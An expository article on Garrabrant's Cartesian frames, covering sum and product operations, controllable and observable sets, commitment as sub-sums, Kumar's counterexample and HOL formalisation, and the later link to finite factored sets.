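Both operations preserve biextensional equivalence. If C ≃ C′ and D ≃ D′, then C ⊕ D ≃ C′ ⊕ D′ and C & D ≃ C′ & D′. A modeller can therefore remove duplicate rows and columns before or after combining the frames and get an equivalent result.

For the sum, it is enough to see what happens to duplicates in C.

- If rows a and a′ of C match, they also match in C ⊕ D, because an option from C uses only C's half of each pair of environments.
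- If columns e and e′ of C match, then (e, f) and (e′, f) match for every f in F. Options from C give the same world in both, and options from D depend only on f.

So deleting duplicates from C or D removes only duplicates from the sum. The result for the product follows by duality, since transposing turns duplicate rows into duplicate columns and vice versa.

Combining two tidy tables can still create new duplicates. The sum of two one-cell frames that both contain x has two identical rows.

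### Where the arithmetic breaks down

If the sum really worked like taking the larger of two numbers, adding a frame to itself would change nothing. Let C be the single row (w₀ w₁), with w₀ and w₁ different. Its agent is a bystander with no choice to make. The sum of C with itself is

| C ⊕ C | e₀e₀ | e₀e₁ | e₁e₀ | e₁e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first copy | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| second copy | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

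No two rows or columns are identical, so C ⊕ C is not equivalent to C. The bystander now has a choice, which affects the outcome in the two middle columns. It is as if she used to watch one coin land and can now pick which of two coins to watch. If both copies describe the same coin, the middle columns can't occur, and deleting them leaves a sub-sum equivalent to C.

There are morphisms in both directions between C and C ⊕ C, so the two agents are equally strong in Garrabrant's sense, even though the frames are not equivalent. More generally, if a finite frame has n distinct columns, its sum with itself has n². So a finite C is equivalent to C ⊕ C exactly when n is 0 or 1. By duality, it is equivalent to C & C exactly when it has at most one distinct row. The bystander's frame meets this second condition. Its product with itself is the row (w₀ w₁ w₀ w₁), which reduces to (w₀ w₁) when we delete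 duplicate columns.

The distributive law fails too. Multiplication distributes over addition, and "and" distributes over "or", but & does not distribute over ⊕. Let X, Y and Z be one-cell frames containing three different worlds x, y and z. Then Y ⊕ Z has two rows and one column, and taking the product with X adds a column:

| X & (Y ⊕ Z) | | |
|---|---|---|
| choose Y | x | y |
| choose Z | x | z |

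On the other side, X & Y is the single row (x y) and X & Z is the single row (x z), so their sum has four columns:

| (X & Y) ⊕ (X & Z) | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose X & Y | x | x | y | y |
| choose X & Z | x | z | x | z |

Suppose x means a diner goes hungry, y means she gets soup and z means she gets stew. In the first table, the kitchen is either closed or open, and if it is open she can choose either dish. In the second, she orders first and the kitchen then decides whether to serve her. The second table's two extra columns are kitchens that would serve one dish but not the other. The diner is stronger in the first table because she has the same options and faces fewer possible kitchens. Exchanging the roles of agent and environment shows that ⊕ doesn't distribute over & either.

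Unlike &, the tensor ⊗ distributes over the sum. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves that (C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D and (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D) are the same up to relabelling. The tensor's dual, written ⅋ and pronounced "par", distributes over & in the same way. So although & is the product in the category-theoretic sense, ⊗ is the one that behaves like multiplication, which fits Garrabrant's classification of & as an additive operation.

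## What the operations say about control, observation and commitment

A Cartesian frame has no built-in actions or senses. Garrabrant recovers something like them from the table, and the slides of the October 2020 talk compare controllable sets of worlds to an agent's outputs and observable sets to its inputs. For a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W and a set S of worlds:

- S is ensurable, as before, if some row lies entirely inside S.
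- S is controllable if both S and its complement, W∖S, are ensurable.
- S is observable if for any two options a₀ and a₁ there is an option a that follows the policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". Wherever a leads into S, it must give the same world as a₀, and wherever it leads outside S, the same world as a₁.

The slides give these sets for three versions of the umbrella agent. The table below omits the empty set and W, which all three agents observe trivially.

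| Agent | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|
| can't see the weather | whether she carries an umbrella | nothing |
| sees the weather | whether she carries an umbrella, and whether carrying it matches the rain | whether it rains |
| sees the weather, but a meteor may strike before her birth | nothing | whether it rains, and whether the meteor strikes |

The possible meteor removes all her control. Every row now contains the meteor world m, so she can't ensure any set that excludes m. For every S, either S or its complement excludes m, so she can't ensure both, as control over S requires.

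### What the combined agents can guarantee

Row (a, b) of the product C & D contains exactly the worlds in row a of C and those in row b of D. It lies inside S if and only if both of those rows do. The agent of C & D can therefore ensure exactly the sets that C's agent and D's agent can both ensure:

Ensure(C & D) = Ensure(C) ∩ Ensure(D).

If it is certainly raining, the umbrella agent can ensure any set that contains ur or nr. If it is certainly sunny, she can ensure any set that contains us or ns. In the product, she can ensure only sets that meet both conditions, such as {ur, ns}.

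For the sum, suppose first that both frames have at least one environment. Row a of C ⊕ D then contains the same worlds as row a of C, though it may repeat them, and the same goes for the rows from D. So the sum's agent can ensure whatever either agent could:

Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D).

The formula also holds if one of the frames has options but no environments, because that frame's agent and the sum's agent then both ensure every set. Garrabrant therefore only has to exclude null. Adding null to a frame can let the sum's agent ensure sets that neither frame's agent could ensure.

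The sum's spurious environments don't affect what Alice can ensure in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the seven sub-sums of her two commitments has one row containing the payoffs 2 and 0 and another containing 3 and 1, so she can ensure exactly the sets that contain both payoffs from at least one row. She can therefore guarantee the same things whether or not Bob can react to her choice, though his ability to react may change what she should do.

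### Control as a morphism from a sum

Garrabrant also defines these notions using morphisms. Let 1_S be the frame with a single option b and the members of S as its environments. Environment s results in world s, so the frame's table is one row listing the worlds in S. The agent cannot affect which world results, but the world is guaranteed to be in S.

S is ensurable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C. Such a morphism (g, h) sends b to some option a of C, and sends each environment e of C to a member h(e) of S. The morphism condition requires a · e = h(e), so row a lies inside S. Conversely, if row a lies inside S, setting g(b) = a and h(e) = a · e gives a morphism.

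For control, Garrabrant takes the sum 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S}. Its agent has two options, "S" and "not S", and each of its environments specifies one world in S and one outside it. If W contains the four umbrella worlds and S is {ur, us}, the sum is

| 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S} | ur, nr | ur, ns | us, nr | us, ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | ur | ur | us | us |
| not S | nr | ns | nr | ns |

S is controllable in C exactly when there is a morphism from the sum 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S} to C. Because the sum is a coproduct, such a morphism exists exactly when there are morphisms to C from both 1_S and 1_{W∖S}, which means that S and W∖S are both ensurable in C.

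For the umbrella agent who can't see the weather, the morphism sends "S" to carrying the umbrella and "not S" to leaving it at home. It sends rain to the column (ur, nr) and sun to (us, ns). It never uses the two middle columns, in which the weather depends on her choice. This is allowed because a morphism doesn't have to use every column of the frame it starts from. If we add the meteor, there is no morphism, because the meteor's column in C contains m in every row, while every column of the sum contains one world in S and one outside it.

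### Kumar's counterexample

A set is controllable in C & D exactly when it is controllable in both C and D. Garrabrant originally claimed that, leaving null aside, a set is controllable in C ⊕ D exactly when it is controllable in at least one of them. In a comment on the post, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, x and y:

| C | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | y | x |
| a₁ | x | x |

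| D | f₀ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | x | y |
| b₁ | y | y |

C's agent can ensure {x} by choosing a₁ but can't ensure {y}. D's agent can ensure {y} by choosing b₁ but can't ensure {x}. Neither agent controls anything. The agent of C ⊕ D can choose either a₁ or b₁, so she can ensure either set and controls which world results.

An even smaller counterexample uses the one-entry frames (x) and (y). Each has one option and one environment, so neither agent can affect the outcome. Their sum has two options, one leading to x and the other to y, so its agent determines the outcome by choosing between the frames.

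This sum is also the frame 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S} for S = {x}, so the definition of control already contained a counterexample to the claim. For any S other than the empty set and W, the agents of 1_S and 1_{W∖S} control nothing, because each has only one option, but the agent of their sum controls S.

Garrabrant thanked Kumar and deleted the claim. The corresponding statement is true for ensurable sets, the only kind that earlier versions of the theory dealt with. It fails for controllable sets because controlling S requires being able to ensure S and being able to ensure W∖S, and these two abilities may come from different frames. If neither frame is null, S is controllable in C ⊕ D exactly when at least one of the agents can ensure S and at least one can ensure W∖S.

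### Observation as a product

The product gives a second definition of observation. S is observable in C exactly when C ≃ C₀ & C₁ for some frames C₀ and C₁, where every world in C₀'s table is in S and every world in C₁'s table is outside it. For example, the frame of the umbrella agent who sees the weather is the product of a rain frame and a sun frame.

To see that such a product provides every conditional policy, take any two of its options, (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁). The policy "the first if S, otherwise the second" is the option (a₀, b₁):

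- In an environment from C₀, it gives the same world as (a₀, b₀), and that world is in S.
- In an environment from C₁, it gives the same world as (a₁, b₁), and that world is outside S.

The product contains this option because every pair is one of its options. The result also holds for C, since adding or deleting duplicate rows and columns can't remove the last copy of a policy.

For the converse, suppose that S is observable in C by the original definition. Then no column of C can contain both worlds in S and worlds outside it. If column e did, we could choose a₀ with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ with a₁ · e inside S. Observability would then require an option that implements the policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If this option led into S at e, it would have to match a₀, which leads outside S. If it led outside S, it would have to match a₁, which leads inside. So no such option exists, which contradicts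 the observability of S.

So we can split C's columns into those inside S, which form C₀, and those outside, which form C₁, and keep all of C's rows in both. Each option (a₀, a₁) of C₀ & C₁ then has the same row as the policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁", which C already contains. Each option a of C has the same row as (a, a). The two tables therefore match once we delete duplicates. (If C has no options, the result is immediate.)

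Garrabrant likes this definition because it breaks an observing agent into two agents. One decides what to do given a promise that the world will be in S, and the other decides given a promise that it will be outside S.

### Why no agent observes what it controls

An agent can both control and observe a set S only if its frame is equivalent to ⊤. Suppose C's agent can do both, and write C ≃ C₀ & C₁ as before. Since the product's agent can ensure S, so can C₁'s agent. But C₁'s table contains no worlds in S, so the row that ensures S must be empty, which means C₁ has no environments. The same argument with W∖S shows that C₀ has none either. C therefore has no environments, so it is equivalent to ⊤.

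If the agent can observe S and ensure it, but not necessarily prevent it, only the first half of the argument applies. C₁ still has no environments, so every world in C's table is in S, which means S happens whatever the agent and the environment do.

Observation in this sense is the ability to respond to something, which is different from having information about it. An agent with a single option observes every set of worlds, because the only policies she could be asked to follow combine that option with itself. If a frame has one environment and an option for every world, its agent can bring about any world but observes only the empty set and the set of all worlds. The umbrella agent even "observes" whether the meteor strikes, although she is never born if it does, because all her options lead to the same outcome in that case. Garrabrant accepts these results because the framework starts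 from choices, and its closest thing to an input is something an agent can condition her choices on.

### The tensor version and the null frame

A later post in the series gives eight definitions of observation. One of them replaces the product with the tensor, which combines agents into a team. For the umbrella agent, one member of the team decides what to do in rain and has no influence in sun, and the other decides what to do in sun and has no influence in rain:

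| Rain member | r | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | us | ns |
| don't carry | nr | us | ns |

| Sun member | s | ur | nr |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | us | ur | nr |
| don't carry | ns | ur | nr |

Their tensor is equivalent to the frame of the agent who sees the weather. It differs from the product in what each part of the agent takes for granted. In the product, the rain agent is promised that it will rain. In the tensor, the rain member is promised only that her choice won't matter if it doesn't. Garrabrant prefers the tensor version, even though it is more complicated, because it is easier to relax. One can describe an agent whose choices have a very small effect when it is sunny, whereas a promise of rain rules out sun entirely.

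The two versions agree except on frames with no options, where Kumar found a counterexample. Under the original definition, every set is observable in null, because null has no options and so no policies to check. The product version gives the same result, since null & null is null. The tensor version's recipe divides null into two members that are both null. The environments of a tensor C ⊗ D are the morphisms from C to D\*, and there is exactly one morphism from null to its dual, consisting of two empty functions. So null ⊗ null has no options but one environment, which makes it 0. Since 0 and null are not equivalent, null fails the tensor version's test. Kumar confirmed that an exception for frames with no options fixes the problem.

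### Commitment as part of a sub-sum

C is an additive subagent of D if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame. The simplest way to get one is for D's agent to give up some of her options. *Cartesian Frames* uses the driver as an example. If the driver with three roads commits not to take the country road, she becomes the driver with two, who is therefore an additive subagent of the driver with three.

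These two descriptions, as part of a sub-sum and as the result of a commitment, always agree. Suppose D has options Y and environments Z, and its agent commits to a subset X of Y. Let C keep the rows in X and let C′ keep the rest. The columns of C ⊕ C′ are all pairs of environments from Z. If we keep only the pairs (z, z), in which the environment does the same thing whichever part of Y the agent chooses from, we get D's table back. Crossing out the rows of C′ then leaves C, and crossing out the rows of C leaves C′, so D is a sub-sum of the two. Conversely, if D is a sub-sum of C and C′, the definition guarantees that we can recover C by crossing out rows of D.

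In the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs (z, z) are Bob's two real moves. A modeller who starts with Alice's actual frame and removes an option already knows how the columns of the two committed frames correspond. Splitting an agent by commitments is therefore unambiguous, but recombining the committed frames is ambiguous because the frames alone don't determine which columns correspond.

A team member is a different kind of subagent because the other members' choices become part of her environment. Recombining the members requires the tensor.

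A commitment can only reduce what an agent ensures and controls, but it can either reduce or increase what the agent observes. If the umbrella agent who sees the weather commits to ignoring it, only "always carry" and "never carry" remain, and she no longer observes rain. If she then commits to always carrying, she has one option left and observes everything. A stronger agent may therefore observe more or less than a weaker one.

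An agent can also commit to a set of worlds S by keeping only the options that ensure S. Ruling those options out is different from committing to the complement of S. In Kumar's frame C, committing to {x} leaves the row (x x), and ruling that row out leaves (y x). Committing to {y} leaves no rows, because no row of C ensures {y}.

This notion of commitment leaves out a common reason to commit, which is to influence other people. An additive subagent has fewer options but faces the same environment. If Bob might copy Alice, the sum already has a column for that, and committing beforehand doesn't change the outcome of cooperating in that column. To represent a commitment that makes Bob more likely to copy Alice, a modeller would need to add probabilities, or remove columns as well as rows.

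Removing columns is the dual operation, which Garrabrant and colleagues call assuming. If the umbrella agent assumes there will be no meteor, she regains control over whether she carries an umbrella.

### Checking the proofs

Kumar also set out to formalise the series in HOL, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof in higher-order logic. The category of all frames over W was too big to represent there, so Kumar asked whether allowing only finite sets of options and environments would be enough. Garrabrant had mostly imagined finite cases and thought this restriction would lose little.

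Kumar also found a gap in the proof that the product and tensor definitions of observation agree. The proof relied on two environments being equal, but they might only have been duplicates. With help from Rohin Shah, Kumar repaired it by first deleting duplicate rows and columns from the component frames. Neither this gap nor the exception for null affects the product definition. Kumar's counterexample to the claim about control was more serious because it refuted the claim for ordinary frames.

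### Later treatments

Later work makes little use of the sum and product. Garrabrant and colleagues define 0 and ⊤ in an appendix but never define ⊕ or &. They define additive subagents directly by commitment, so they don't need sub-sums, and they use the word "additive" because adding options gives back the larger agent. They prove in their decomposition theorem that every subagent arises in two steps, in which the larger agent commits to some of its options and then hands part of the remaining choice to the environment. They mention that operations on frames correspond to those of linear logic, but leave that connection for future work.

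Stuart Armstrong compared the frames with another formalism, generalised models, and wrote about how to see a Cartesian frame as one of them.

Garrabrant later developed finite factored sets, which describe a finite set of possibilities by a list of independent questions. Each combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility, as a pair of coordinates picks out one point on a grid. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Daniel Filan asked how subagents fit into this theory. Garrabrant hoped to carry over much of the work on frames, and proposed that C is a subagent of D if D "screens off" C from the world, meaning that once we know D's output, learning about C gives us no further information about the world. For example, a department would be a subagent of its company if it influenced the world only through the company's official decisions.

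The translation isn't exact, because screening off treats C and the world symmetrically and the definition for frames does not. Garrabrant acknowledged that the translation may lose something. Under the new definition, one can also combine any two sets of choices into a larger agent by considering them jointly. This resembles the tensor more than the sum, because it is closer to forming a team than to choosing between two situations.
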